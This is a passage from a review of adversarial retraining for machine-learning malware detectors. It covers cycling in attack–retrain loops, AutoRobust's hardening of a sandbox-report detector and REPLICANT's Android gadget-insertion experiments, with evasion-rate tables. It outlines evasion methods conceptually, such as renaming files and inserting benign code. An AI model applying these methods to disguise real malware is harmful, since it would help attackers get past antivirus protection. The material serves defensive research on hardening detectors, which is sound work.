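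In their model, a linear classifier separates two classes, and the attacker can move every feature up or down by at most ε. Each feature averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other. They call a feature non-robust if the size of μ is no more than ε, because the attacker can then erase or reverse the difference between the two averages.

This example uses μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the values in one of their experiments. The table shows the first class, and the second class is its mirror image.

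| Round | Weight before the attack | Attacker's shift | Average after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.02 | +0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |

The attacker and defender take turns, each making the best response to the other's latest move. Each attack shifts features so far that they become evidence for the opposite class, and the defender then learns to use that evidence. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

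In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Here the attacker would shift the feature's average by exactly −0.01, to zero. The feature would then carry no information, so the defender would give it no weight, and the attacker would gain nothing from another shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that their model always has such an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features. Alternating best responses do not reach an equilibrium because the attacker shifts the average by the full 0.02 whenever the feature's weight is not zero.

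They tested this on artificial data with one robust feature, which was correct 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on unaltered data and 0% accurate under attack. They also trained a classifier with a formula for the worst attack built into its loss, so that the attack changed along with the weights. It was 70% accurate both with and without the attack, as expected of a classifier that relies on the robust feature.

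The same problem appeared in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, alternating training reached about 20% accuracy under attack, compared with about 80% for the method with the built-in attack. Training the classifier more thoroughly between attacks made alternating training worse. With a single small update per attack, the two methods performed about equally well. Defenders who fully retrain a detector on each new batch may likewise fit it too closely to the latest attack.

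Malware features can flip in a similar way. Suppose 30% of benign programs and 10% of malware import a certain function, and the detector scores that function independently of other features. The function counts as evidence that a program is benign, so the attacker adds it to all the malware. If the defender then retrains with the altered malware in place of the original, the function appears in every malicious example and counts as evidence of malware. The attacker stops adding it, and the cycle starts again. If the defender instead kept the original malware alongside one altered copy of each sample, the function would appear in 55% of the malicious examples and would still count as evidence of malware after the attacker stopped adding it.

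In some games, the players' moves can still cycle even when the players learn from all past rounds. Balcan and colleagues cite earlier work on a family of learning methods with this problem. RAD avoids it because it works with a finite set of vectors and never adds the same one twice for the same sample.

### Which assumptions MalGAN meets

Neither theory describes Hu and Tan's experiment exactly.

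| Assumption | Does it hold for MalGAN's ten rounds? |
|---|---|
| There are finitely many feature vectors (RAD) | Yes |
| The defender keeps all adversarial examples (RAD) | Hu and Tan don't say |
| Retraining continues until the attack finds nothing new (RAD) | No, the attack was still succeeding after ten rounds |
| The attack finds the best alteration (RAD's exact bound) | Not guaranteed, because the generator learns from an imperfect substitute |
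| The attack gives one answer for each sample and detector (RAD's exact bound) | No, the generator's random inputs can change its answer |
| The defender trains only on the latest attack (Balcan and colleagues) | Hu and Tan don't say |
| The detector is linear and the attacker can move features in both directions (Balcan and colleagues) | No, the detector was a forest and the attacker could only add features |

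If Hu and Tan discarded the old examples, the forest may have been caught in a cycle like the one Balcan and colleagues describe.

### Training the attack and the defence together

A defender could also try to reach an equilibrium by letting both sides learn. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) tested this with image classifiers. Its defence monitors incoming queries without retraining the classifier. When a query looks like part of an attack, the defence returns the second most likely label instead of the first. Both sides use reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error. The attacker tunes the settings of an existing attack, while the defender learns how similar a query must be to earlier suspicious ones before the defence switches the label.

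The table shows the success rates of two attacks, BAGS and HSJA, on small colour photographs. An attack succeeded if it changed the label to a chosen target while keeping the image close to the original.

| Contest | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, no query defence | 5% | 100% |
| Trained attack, no query defence | 100% | 100% |
| Standard attack, fixed defence | 0% | 7% |
| Trained attack, fixed defence | 93% | 85% |
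| Standard attack, defence trained against it | 0% | 0% |
| Attack trained against that defence | 30% | 2% |
| Defence trained against that attack | 0% | 0% |
| Both learning at once, best result for the attack | 5% | 23% |
| Both learning at once, best result for the defence | 0% | 1% |

The fixed defence looked excellent until the attack adapted to it, much as a retrained malware detector does against an unchanged generator. After that, whichever side had learned last had the advantage, but the swings became smaller. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues interpret this as a sign of equilibrium, though the evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of alternations and 100 test attacks per contest. When both sides learned at once, the usual convergence guarantees no longer applied, and HSJA's success rate ranged from 1% to 23% depending on which run the researchers chose.

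When the trained defence first resisted the adaptive attacks, they also expanded the attacker's options, letting it rotate, crop and otherwise transform its queries to make them look less alike. With these extra options, BAGS reached 30% against the trained defence, so any equilibrium they found applies to an attacker that has them.

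## AutoRobust: fifteen rounds that ended with almost no evasion

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) used their method, AutoRobust, to run fifteen rounds of attack and retraining on a model from a well-known company's commercial antivirus product. Attackers evaded the original two-class model in roughly three quarters of their attempts. After the last round, newly trained attackers succeeded in at most 1.6% of attempts. This result was very different from that of MalGAN's ten rounds, even though AutoRobust's attacker knew more about the detector and could make more kinds of changes.

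### A detector that reads sandbox reports

AutoRobust's detector classifies a report on what a program did while running in a sandbox, whereas Hu and Tan's forest classified programs by the API functions they use. Malware authors often compress or encrypt their files, which hides much of what static analysis looks for, but the program still has to open files and run commands to do harm.

The detector uses the summary section of each report, which lists entries in 13 categories. One category lists all the files the program used, and three more list those it read, wrote and deleted. Another four do the same for keys in the Windows registry, a database of settings. The other five list the commands the program ran, the API functions it looked up, the services it created, the services it started, and its mutexes, which are named locks that programs use to coordinate access to shared resources.

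An average report has about 1,000 entries and 70,000 characters. The entries are free text, so no fixed list of features can cover them all. The detector instead uses hierarchical multiple-instance learning (HMIL), described in *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (Pevný, Lisý and colleagues, 2022). An HMIL model turns each entry into a fixed-length list of numbers. It merges the lists within each category, for example by averaging them, and then merges the categories. In AutoRobust's detector, the result is 32 numbers, however long the report is, and the final layers use them to classify the program.

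Merging can make a detector easy to fool. Suppose two of a program's ten file entries look suspicious and count as 1, while the others count as 0. The average is 0.2. If the attacker adds 90 ordinary entries, the average falls to 0.02, although both suspicious entries are still there.

Cortellazzi and colleagues ran 26,200 Windows programs for 150 seconds each on virtual machines without network access. Of these, 8,600 were benign and 17,600 were malware from three families, Virlock, Vobfus and Shipup. They chose families that still behave maliciously without an internet connection. They tested a two-class model, which separates malware from benign programs, and a multiclass model.

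### Changes that a real program could show

The attacker may add entries in all 13 categories and replace entries in every category except API functions, but may not remove any. Replacing a file name rarely harms malware, but replacing an API function would mean rewriting the code that depends on it.

A new name also has to appear everywhere the old one did. Cortellazzi and colleagues give the example of malware that uses netsh, a Windows tool, to change the firewall's rules. The attacker can't change the command without risking breaking the attack, but can rename the file malicious.exe to hello.exe. AutoRobust then updates the name in the file categories and in every command that mentions it.

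In one successful attack, the malware originally created and launched vbxjf.exe. In the altered report, that file is named marionette.exe and is in a different folder. The malware's own file also has a new name and location, and there is an extra mutex. The detector classified the program as benign even though the API functions were unchanged. The altered report also contains a path with more than 60 nested folders named after random English words, which would look odd to a human analyst. The path is far longer than the 260 characters that Windows traditionally allows, so some of the permitted changes may be harder to reproduce than the rules suggest.

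Cortellazzi and colleagues altered the reports instead of building new malware. As a check, they modified the sandbox's monitoring software to replace names while a program was running and use each replacement consistently from then on. An attacker would have to build such changes into the malware itself and run the new version in a sandbox to see the full result.

Working on reports also saved time. Cortellazzi and colleagues note that building a new version of the malware for every change would take considerable engineering effort, and that running each version would be slow. The attacker on the two-class model tried between 50,000 and 300,000 changes per round. At 150 seconds per run, fifteen such rounds would take between three and a half and 21 years if the versions ran one at a time. With 100 virtual machines in parallel, they would in principle take between two and eleven weeks, which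 might well be practical for an antivirus company.

### One round, step by step

The attacker is a reinforcement-learning agent that learns which changes lower the detector's malware score. Cortellazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, including the training data and the detector's weights. Each round has six steps:

1. Create a new agent that has learned nothing from earlier rounds.
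2. Give it a malware report that the detector classifies correctly, in the form of the detector's own 32-number summary.
3. Let the agent choose a change and apply it throughout the report.
4. Reward the agent if the malware score falls and the score for the class it wants to imitate rises.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the report evades detection or the agent has used its budget of 1,000 or 2,000 changes, then move on to another report.
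6. After a set number of changes, add all the adversarial reports to the pool from earlier rounds, and train the detector for one epoch on a mixture of the pool and the original data.

For each change, the agent decides what to do, where and how. It can add an entry, replace entries in order, or replace the entry that most affects the detector's output. To find that entry, AutoRobust uses a method by Pevný and colleagues that ranks parts of the report by their influence on the output, then searches for the smallest combination of parts that the detector would still put in the same class as the full report.

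The agent also picks one of the 13 categories and one of four kinds of replacement text: random characters, English words, words typical of the class it imitates, or a mixture. That makes at most 3 × 13 × 4 = 156 combinations, few enough for the agent to learn with reports of any length. But this leaves much of the attack to chance. The agent can choose to add an API function, for instance, but it can't choose which one. AutoRobust draws the new entry at random from those found in the imitated class, weighted by how common they are.

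### Attack success after fifteen rounds

Cortellazzi and colleagues compared AutoRobust with ordinary training and with gradient-based adversarial training, the standard method for images. The table shows attack success rates on malware that neither the detector nor the agent had seen.

| Model | Training | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered programs |
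|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class | Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Two-class | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Two-class | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Multiclass | Ordinary | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Multiclass | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Multiclass | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

The original models were often very easy to evade, sometimes with as few as ten changes to a report of about 1,000 entries. Gradient-based training barely helped because it alters the numbers inside the model, and most of those alterations don't match any report a real program could produce, so the detector learned to withstand attacks it would never face.

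AutoRobust reduced attack success to zero for attacks with 1,000 changes, but a few attacks with 2,000 changes still worked, although according to the paper's text it consistently reaches zero. The difference is small for a laboratory result, but an attacker who can try many malicious programs needs only one to get through.

The hardened detectors also didn't achieve these rates by flagging everything, a possibility that several of the GAN studies leave open. The two-class model misclassified only 0.9% of unaltered programs. If a third of the test programs were benign, as in the full dataset, and every error was a false alarm, the model would have wrongly flagged about 2.7% of benign programs. The true rate is probably lower, but 2.7% would be a lot for software that scans every program on a customer's computer.

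### Why the attacker has to start from scratch

Cortellazzi and colleagues use two measurements that are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of adversarial reports that the detector classifies correctly after retraining. The reports come from a separate test set, but the agent that altered them also produced the examples the detector has just trained on, so this is an unchanged-attacker test. The final evaluation measures attack success with a new agent trained against the finished detector.

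Over the fifteen rounds, robust accuracy stayed near 100% while attack success took several rounds to fall to around zero. A defender who looked only at robust accuracy could have stopped after the first round and released a detector that the next agent would evade. The early rounds therefore resembled MalGAN's, with a detector that recognised the last attack but not the next one. (In the paper's main results, robust accuracy equals 100% minus attack success, apart from rounding, so there the same term refers to the stricter test.)

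The agents start from scratch because those from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector. Cortellazzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the same permitted changes allow many different strategies, and that a detector can learn to stop one without stopping the others. For example, an agent that has settled on renaming files may rarely try anything else, so its failure is weak evidence that the detector would stop attacks that add commands.

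MalGAN's generator, by contrast, needed at most one epoch of retraining to evade the new forest. An attacker trained from scratch is therefore not always a harder test for the detector than one that is retrained. A new agent explores more widely, but it also has to relearn everything that still works. A cautious defender would run both kinds of attacker and report the result of whichever did better.

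### A theorem about the best possible attacker

Cortellazzi and colleagues also prove a theorem about what such a test can establish. Suppose an attacker earns a reward of 1 for each malware report that evades detection within the budget and 0 for each one that doesn't. Its average reward is then simply its attack success rate. The theorem states that a detector is robust with probability *p* exactly when:

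$$p = 1-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]$$

*R* is the reward and π\* is the best possible strategy using the permitted changes. If that strategy succeeds with 2% of malware reports, *p* is 0.98.

This is close to a definition, and the difficulty is finding π\*. Cortellazzi and colleagues argue that *p* can be found by training a new agent until it converges, meaning that further training would no longer improve its strategy. But an agent can converge on a strategy that isn't the best, so the two-class model's 98.4% against 2,000 changes is only an upper limit on *p*.

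Their own results suggest that the agents did fall short. An attacker allowed 2,000 changes can do everything that one allowed 1,000 can, so the best possible attacker never does worse with the larger budget. Yet when the budget doubled, attack success fell from 72.2% to 71.8% against the two-class model with gradient-based training, and from 100% to 99.8% against the ordinary multiclass model. If the same detector faced both budgets, at least one agent in each pair missed available attacks. These gaps are tiny, but they occurred against detectors that were easy to evade, where an agent has plenty of successes to learn from.

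A hardened detector is much harder for the attacking agent to learn from. At the end of the attacks on AutoRobust's models, the average malware score was still between 0.98 and the maximum of 1.00, so most attacks were far from succeeding. The agent is rewarded for lowering that score, so when none of its changes has much effect, it gets little indication of what to try next. MalGAN's generator has the same problem when the substitute detector is too confident.

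Failed attempts also use up training time. The two-class agents trained for 50,000 to 300,000 steps per round, with up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps per report. That allowed thousands of attempts against the original detector, where ten changes could be enough, but only 25 to 300 against a detector that catches everything. The final attack was more extensive than those during training, which makes the result more convincing. But *REPLICANT*, a later study extending the method, found that the number of new adversarial examples collapsed after five rounds if the agents' training time stayed the same.

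In *SoK*, a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) looked for 11 pitfalls. The most common was policy convergence, which affected 71.2% of the papers.

The theorem also covers only the permitted changes. A detector with *p* = 1 could still fail against an attacker who found a way to remove entries, or to make a program behave differently when it detects a sandbox.

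### Why the outcome differed from MalGAN's

The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | MalGAN's ten rounds | AutoRobust's fifteen rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Random forest | HMIL neural network |
| Input | 160 yes/no API features | Text entries in 13 categories |
| Permitted changes | Add any features | Add entries in 13 categories, replace them in 12 |
| Limit on changes | None | 1,000 or 2,000 |
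| Attacker's knowledge | Feature list and verdicts | Everything, including the weights |
| Attacker in each round | Retrained generator | New agent |
| Old adversarial examples | Hu and Tan don't say | Kept |
| Malware | About 54,000 programs from a sharing website | 17,600 programs from three families |

AutoRobust's detector may have held partly because its attacker had less control over its changes than MalGAN's did. MalGAN's generator can add each of the 160 functions independently, so it can produce exactly the combination that never appeared in the malware a forest was trained on. AutoRobust's agent adds functions at random from a list, so it would find a specific combination only by luck. The attacker's knowledge and the list of permitted changes can't explain the result, because AutoRobust's attacker knew more than MalGAN's and had a longer list.

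The pool of adversarial examples is another likely cause. AutoRobust keeps its old examples, as Li and colleagues' guarantee for repeated retraining requires. It doesn't meet all of the guarantee's conditions, though, because it runs for a fixed number of rounds and draws only a sample from the pool. The ratio of original to adversarial reports also affected accuracy on unaltered programs. The multiclass model's accuracy on these programs dropped in some rounds, partly because it was forgetting what it had learned from the original data, and the problem shrank when Cortellazzi and colleagues adjusted the ratio.

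The retraining method could matter too. AutoRobust trains an existing network for one more epoch after each attack, while a defender would normally rebuild a random forest from scratch. Balcan and colleagues' linear classifiers also did better with small updates than with thorough retraining.

Finally, three malware families may be easier to protect against than a large and varied collection. The agent can't remove or replace API functions, so any combination of functions that every Vobfus sample looks up will remain after every attack. If benign programs rarely look up the same combination, the detector can use it to catch the whole family, whatever names the agent gives to files and commands. The malware in MalGAN's experiment also kept its original functions, but a list of 160 common functions offers fewer combinations that benign programs don't share, and a detector would need many more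 of them to cover a more varied collection of malware.

Cortellazzi and colleagues varied the budget, the number of classes and the agent's training settings, but none of the conditions in the table that might explain the different outcome. They acknowledge that they tested only HMIL models, but argue that their theory explains why the method should work on others. However, the theorem defines robustness for any detector without implying that retraining will achieve it.

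The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to rerun AutoRobust and empty the pool after every round. If new agents kept evading the detector, the old examples would have been essential. If evasion still disappeared, the cause would have to be the detector, the malware or the limits of the agent, and the next step would be to try a more precise attacker.

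## REPLICANT: seven detectors, fifteen rounds and an attacker with new options

AutoRobust's experiment differed from MalGAN's in too many ways for a direct comparison. In *REPLICANT* (August 2026), McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran a similar fifteen-round loop under conditions much closer to MalGAN's. Their detectors read Android apps as binary feature vectors, and their attacker could only add features.

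After fifteen rounds, an attacker trained against the new detectors hid about one in ten malicious apps. But when the researchers hardened the detectors against only half of the attacker's options and then gave it the other half, the attacker hid nine in ten.

### Code borrowed from benign apps

The attacker's options are gadgets, self-contained pieces of code taken from benign apps. Inserting a gadget leaves the malware's own code in place, so it only adds features. For the hardening experiments, McFadden and colleagues used the 10,000 most informative features from the Drebin feature list, which covers permissions, API calls, hardware components and network addresses. The attacker had 3,143 gadgets that add at least one of these features.

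Unlike MalGAN's generator, this attacker can't choose each feature independently, because each gadget switches on a small group of features. Some features in a group may make the app look more suspicious, and some gadgets can't go into the same app because their code conflicts.

The attacker is a reinforcement-learning agent that receives the app's current vector and picks a gadget to insert. In the hardening experiments it also receives the detector's malware score, since a defender who attacks their own detector has full access to it. Its reward is five times the drop in that score, so a gadget that lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.70 earns a reward of 1, and one that raises the score earns a negative reward. The agent keeps inserting gadgets until the app evades detection or the agent reaches the step limit.

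McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance which features each gadget switches on, so the agent could train on feature vectors without rebuilding the app after every change.

### The hardening loop

Each of the fifteen rounds has four steps:

1. Create a new agent, as in AutoRobust.
2. Train it against the current detector.
3. Save every altered app that evades the detector at any point during this training, leaving out duplicates.
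4. Add the saved examples to the detector's training data, labelled as malware, and retrain the detector.

The agent trains for twice as long from round 6 and four times as long from round 11.

Step 3 matters because an agent chooses different gadgets as it learns. Early on it tries them almost at random, and some of these attempts succeed. Later it settles on combinations that work reliably. A defender who attacked only with the finished agent would collect many examples of those final combinations and few of anything else. Saving the successes from the whole training run gives the detector a wider variety of altered versions of each app.

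The training data also keep the examples from earlier rounds, which the guarantee for repeated retraining requires.

### Why a falling count can mislead

A defender might watch the number of new adversarial examples and stop retraining when it nears zero. McFadden and colleagues tested how much this number depends on the attacker's effort by running the loop with and without the longer training.

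| Round | New examples, training length constant | New examples, training length doubled every five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,776 | 16,209 |
| 5 | 1,930 | 1,717 |
| 6 | 865 | 1,998 |
| 10 | 134 | 541 |
| 11 | 88 | 3,444 |
| 15 | 82 | 221 |

The two versions were the same for the first five rounds and found similar numbers of new examples. In round 11, the version with constant training found only 88. The other version, whose agents trained for four times as long in that round, found 3,444, even though the detectors in that version had already learned from about 3,500 more examples.

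Doubling the training increased the number of examples from 541 to 3,444, more than sixfold, whereas an agent that found them at a steady rate would have found only about twice as many. Most of the 3,444 probably came late in training, after the point where the shorter runs ended. But the counts combine seven types of detector, so one weak type could account for much of the increase.

Even with the longer training, the agents found 221 new examples in the last round, so the loop stopped before the attack had run out of successes. Doubling the training again might have produced another jump. McFadden and colleagues also don't report how easy the detectors from the constant version were to evade, so we can't tell how much the extra examples from longer training improved the detectors.

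Jurečková and colleagues published similar counts for their three families of Windows malware, and these are also a poor guide to when to stop retraining. For Strab, the number of new examples fell from 128 to 118 and then 25, but rose to 99 in the fourth round before dropping to 1. A defender who stopped after the third round would have missed the 99. For DCRat, the attack produced 155 new examples in each of three rounds and then none, so a defender would have seen no progress until the attack stopped working.

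More training doesn't help if the attack is badly suited to the detector. In earlier tests of PAD-SMA, an Android defence, 15 gradient-based attacks each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time, with no limit on the number of changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) introduced an attack that succeeded against PAD-SMA 94.56% of the time, and 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changes.

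Many of the older attacks came from image recognition. They calculate fractional changes to each feature and then round the results to 0 or 1, which can undo much of the attack. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only the rounding method in one of these attacks, its success rate against PAD-SMA rose from 8.25% to 36.82%. Much of the defence's apparent strength had come from the earlier rounding method.

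### The apps and the detectors

McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, published between 2021 and 2024, of which about 10% were malware. They collected the apps following the recommendations in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), which investigated why the same detectors get very different results on different sets of Android apps. That paper compared two respected datasets covering the same years, and five detectors all scored consistently higher on one of them.

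One likely reason was the rule for labelling an app as malware. The dataset with the higher scores required 15 of VirusTotal's antivirus products to flag an app, and the other required only four. Malware that 15 products recognise is probably easier for a new detector to recognise. McFadden and colleagues required two products to flag an app. Chow and colleagues also recommend sorting apps by publication date, because attackers can change the creation date stored in an app and old malware often reappears. Of the datasets they surveyed, 95% broke at least three of their recommendations.

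McFadden and colleagues hardened seven types of detector:

- A linear support vector machine (SVM).
- SecSVM, a linear model that limits the weight of each feature, so that an attacker has to add more of them.
- A random forest.
- DeepDrebin, the neural-network design that Grosse and colleagues attacked.
- RAMDA, which compresses the feature vector with one neural network and classifies the result with another.
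- HCC, a neural network that learns to place similar apps close together before classifying them.
- DRMD, a neural network that learns to classify apps by reinforcement learning.

They trained each type on apps from 2021 and, separately, on apps from 2022, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. A seed fixes the random parts of an experiment, such as a network's starting weights and how the data is split. The attackers then tried to disguise malware that dated from the two years after the training year. The test is unusually thorough, since most studies of repeated retraining report a single run.

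### Results after fifteen rounds

For comparison, the researchers also hardened the detectors with a greedy attack based on the one by Pierazzi and colleagues. It ranks the gadgets by how much each contributes to a benign verdict and inserts the best ones first. Both attacks used the same gadgets and had full access to the detector. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against detectors hardened with one or the other.

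| Detector | Hardened with learned attacker: learned attack | Hardened with learned attacker: greedy attack | Hardened with greedy attacker: learned attack | Hardened with greedy attacker: greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
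| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| **Mean** | **9.9%** | **16.3%** | **62.4%** | **35.6%** |

Hardening with the learned attacker worked much better on average, and most of the protection extended to the greedy attack, which had contributed no training examples. Detectors hardened with the greedy attack remained vulnerable to the learned one.

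The result for the linear SVM hardened with the greedy attack is the closest to that of MalGAN's ten rounds. The defender kept the old examples through fifteen rounds, but the same attack still succeeded every time. Keeping old examples is therefore not enough if the detector learns too little in each round. The detector's linear design can't explain the failure, because the same type of detector let through only about 10% of attacks after training on the learned attacker's examples.

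The random forest hardened with the greedy attack let through only 7.8% of that attack's later attempts, so it would have looked robust in a test with the greedy attacker alone. The learned attacker, using the same gadgets, evaded it 77.4% of the time. Testing with an attack adapted to the new detector can therefore still overstate robustness if the attack always searches in the same way.

### Variety in the training examples

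McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of hardening to the variety of the examples. The greedy attack always makes the same choices for the same app and detector, and it concentrates on a few highly ranked gadgets in each round. The learned attacker's examples come from all stages of its training and cover many more combinations.

A simplified case shows how large this difference can be. Suppose there are 100 equally useful gadgets, any three are enough to hide an app, and retraining makes a gadget useless once it has appeared in the training examples. If an attacker uses the same three gadgets on every app in a round, the detector learns about three gadgets per round, so fifteen rounds cover at most 45 and leave at least 55 for the next attack. If the attacker instead picks three at random for each app, the first 50 examples cover about 78 of the 100.

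The number of examples could matter as well as their variety. The learned attacker produced tens of thousands over the fifteen rounds, and McFadden and colleagues don't report how many the greedy attack produced. Hardening with randomly chosen gadgets would help separate the two explanations. The researchers tested random choices as an attack, but not as a source of training examples. If random examples hardened the detectors just as well, a defender wouldn't need to train an agent.

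### What the averages leave out

HCC is the clearest exception to the good results. After hardening with the learned attacker, it let through 18.2% of that attacker's attempts but 51.2% of the greedy attacker's. Both attackers could use the same gadgets, so the learned attacker must have missed many evasive combinations, and its success rate understated HCC's weakness by at least 33 percentage points.

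The same applies on a smaller scale to DeepDrebin. Taking the more successful attack for each detector raises the mean from 9.9% to 16.6%, and a third attack or longer training might raise it further. Agents normally trained for 50 updates, each based on 500 attempts to hide an app, and longer training during hardening found many more adversarial examples.

Hardening also made most detectors less accurate on ordinary apps. McFadden and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100. In the first month after training, the mean F1 fell from 80.4 to 74.8 with the learned attacker and to 77.3 with the greedy one.

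If a detector caught 80 of the 100 malicious apps in a set of 1,000 both before and after hardening, a drop in F1 from 80.4 to 74.8 would mean that false alarms rose from about 19 to about 34. F1 doesn't separate false alarms from missed malware, so the real detectors may have missed more malware instead.

The drop in score varied widely between detectors. SecSVM fell from 78.7 to 60.8 and DRMD from 76.8 to 65.9, while DeepDrebin didn't get worse. The random forest lost only 1.5 points, from 83.3 to 81.8, and became the hardest of the seven to evade. Hu and Tan's detector was also a random forest, so its failure under repeated attack doesn't mean that all random forests will fail.

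The tests also left out most of the new malware, because McFadden and colleagues attacked only apps that all seven detectors had caught in their original form. This made the comparison fair, since every attack started from the same apps. But averaged over all detectors and feature lists, ordinary detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024, without any attack. An attack success rate of 9.9% therefore doesn't mean that a hardened detector would catch 90% of malware in use.

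### Giving the attacker new gadgets

In the tests so far, the attacker used in training had the same gadgets as the attacker used in testing. A real attacker can collect code from apps that the defender has never examined. To imitate this, McFadden and colleagues repeated the fifteen rounds with only half of the gadgets. They then tested the hardened detectors against an attacker with the same half, and gave it the other gadgets in five steps, each adding 10% of the full set.

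| Gadgets in hardening | Gadgets in the final attack | Success of learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Half | The same half | 8.7% |
| Half | All | 91.3% |
| All | All | 9.9% |

The first two rows describe the same hardened detectors. The attacker almost always failed when limited to the gadgets used in hardening, but almost always succeeded with the full set. The last row shows that detectors can be hardened against the extra gadgets too. Those trained against all of them let through about a tenth of the attacks.

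The learned attacker's success against detectors hardened with the greedy attack rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Detectors hardened with varied examples did better at every stage, but by the end their advantage had shrunk to about five percentage points.

A linear model shows why the protection can disappear so completely. Suppose an app has a score of 6, the threshold for malware is 3, and features *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* each have a weight of −2. Adding any two of them lowers the score to 2. If the defender trains on malware with *b* and *c*, the weights of those features move to 0, but the weights of *d* and *e* stay the same because these features still occur mainly in benign apps. An attacker limited to *b* and *c* now fails every time, while one who can also add *d* and *e* succeeds as easily as before. Retraining could even make evasion easier if the detector then relied more heavily on *d*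 and *e* to recognise benign apps.

This result is the closest modern counterpart to MalGAN's. In both experiments, the detector learned to resist the additions in its training examples, and the attacker evaded it by adding something else. MalGAN's generator could choose from all 160 functions from the start, but if each version relied on only some of them, the forest was not retrained against the rest. In REPLICANT's test, the researchers created this gap deliberately by holding back half of the gadgets.

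The comparison also suggests that more varied examples might have helped Hu and Tan's forest. When McFadden and colleagues covered the full set with varied examples, fifteen rounds brought attack success down to about 10%. Since the two studies used different detectors, features and attackers, this remains a hypothesis.

Hu and Tan continued their experiment after the attacker had escaped detection, whereas REPLICANT's test ended at that point. McFadden and colleagues didn't harden the detectors again with the full set of gadgets, so they can't say how many more rounds would have restored the protection. Before hardening the detectors again, a defender would have to find out which new gadgets attackers were using, or collect similar ones in advance.

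Attackers can also find new kinds of changes. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting large pieces of benign code often breaks Android apps and switches on many unintended features. Its attack inserts smaller pieces and also disguises features that the malware already has. Disguising a feature can change its value from 1 to 0, and training against added gadgets, however extensive, would not prepare a detector for that.

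### Three years of monthly updates

Detectors also need updating as ordinary apps and malware change. A common method is active learning, in which experts label the apps that a detector classifies with the least confidence, and the detector is then trained on them. McFadden and colleagues simulated this for 2022 to 2024 with 400 apps a month and tested whether the updates preserved the effect of hardening.

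They used two attackers. One was the agent with full access to the detector, and the other was a black-box version that trains on a substitute detector and sees only a benign or malicious verdict from the real one. Against ordinary detectors, the black-box version had evaded detection 78.8% of the time, averaged over 1,764 combinations of substitute and target. It was limited to 20 queries per app and needed 7.4 on average.

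| Detector | F1 over three years | Success with full access | Success with verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary, monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, monthly updates with new adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

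Monthly updates nearly doubled the F1 score of ordinary detectors but barely hindered the attackers. Hardening hindered the attackers much more. It lowered F1 in the first month but raised it slightly over three years, and McFadden and colleagues suggest that the many altered versions of each app helped the detectors cope with later malware.

Ordinary updates to hardened detectors raised attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. New training data can evidently undo part of the hardening, even if nobody has attacked the detector in the meantime. The proposed solution is to run one hardening round each month on the newly collected malware and include the resulting adversarial examples in the update. This kept the F1 score at 49.0 and attack success below 1%.

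However, McFadden and colleagues trained the attackers in this experiment only once, at the beginning, and used them unchanged for all three years. The hardened detectors without updates let through 0.1% of the fixed attacker's attempts, compared with 9.9% in the earlier tests, where the attacker could adapt to the hardened detectors. The two experiments cover somewhat different periods, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

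The 0.6% for detectors with the new kind of update is therefore good evidence that they still resist the original attacker, but weak evidence that they would resist one who adapts every month. The rise to 19.4% under ordinary updates is more conclusive, because those detectors became vulnerable again to an attacker that had learned nothing new. Testing against an adapting attacker would have been fairly easy, since the method already trains a new agent every month to produce adversarial examples. That agent's success on separate malware would have shown how well the detector withstood an up-to-date attack.

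### A continuous attack without retraining

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), another Android defence, leaves the malware detector unchanged and puts a filter in front of it. The "continuous attack" in its subtitle refers to 15 small changes that the filter makes to the features of every incoming app. REPLICANT incorrectly describes this defence as a continuous pipeline of attack and retraining.

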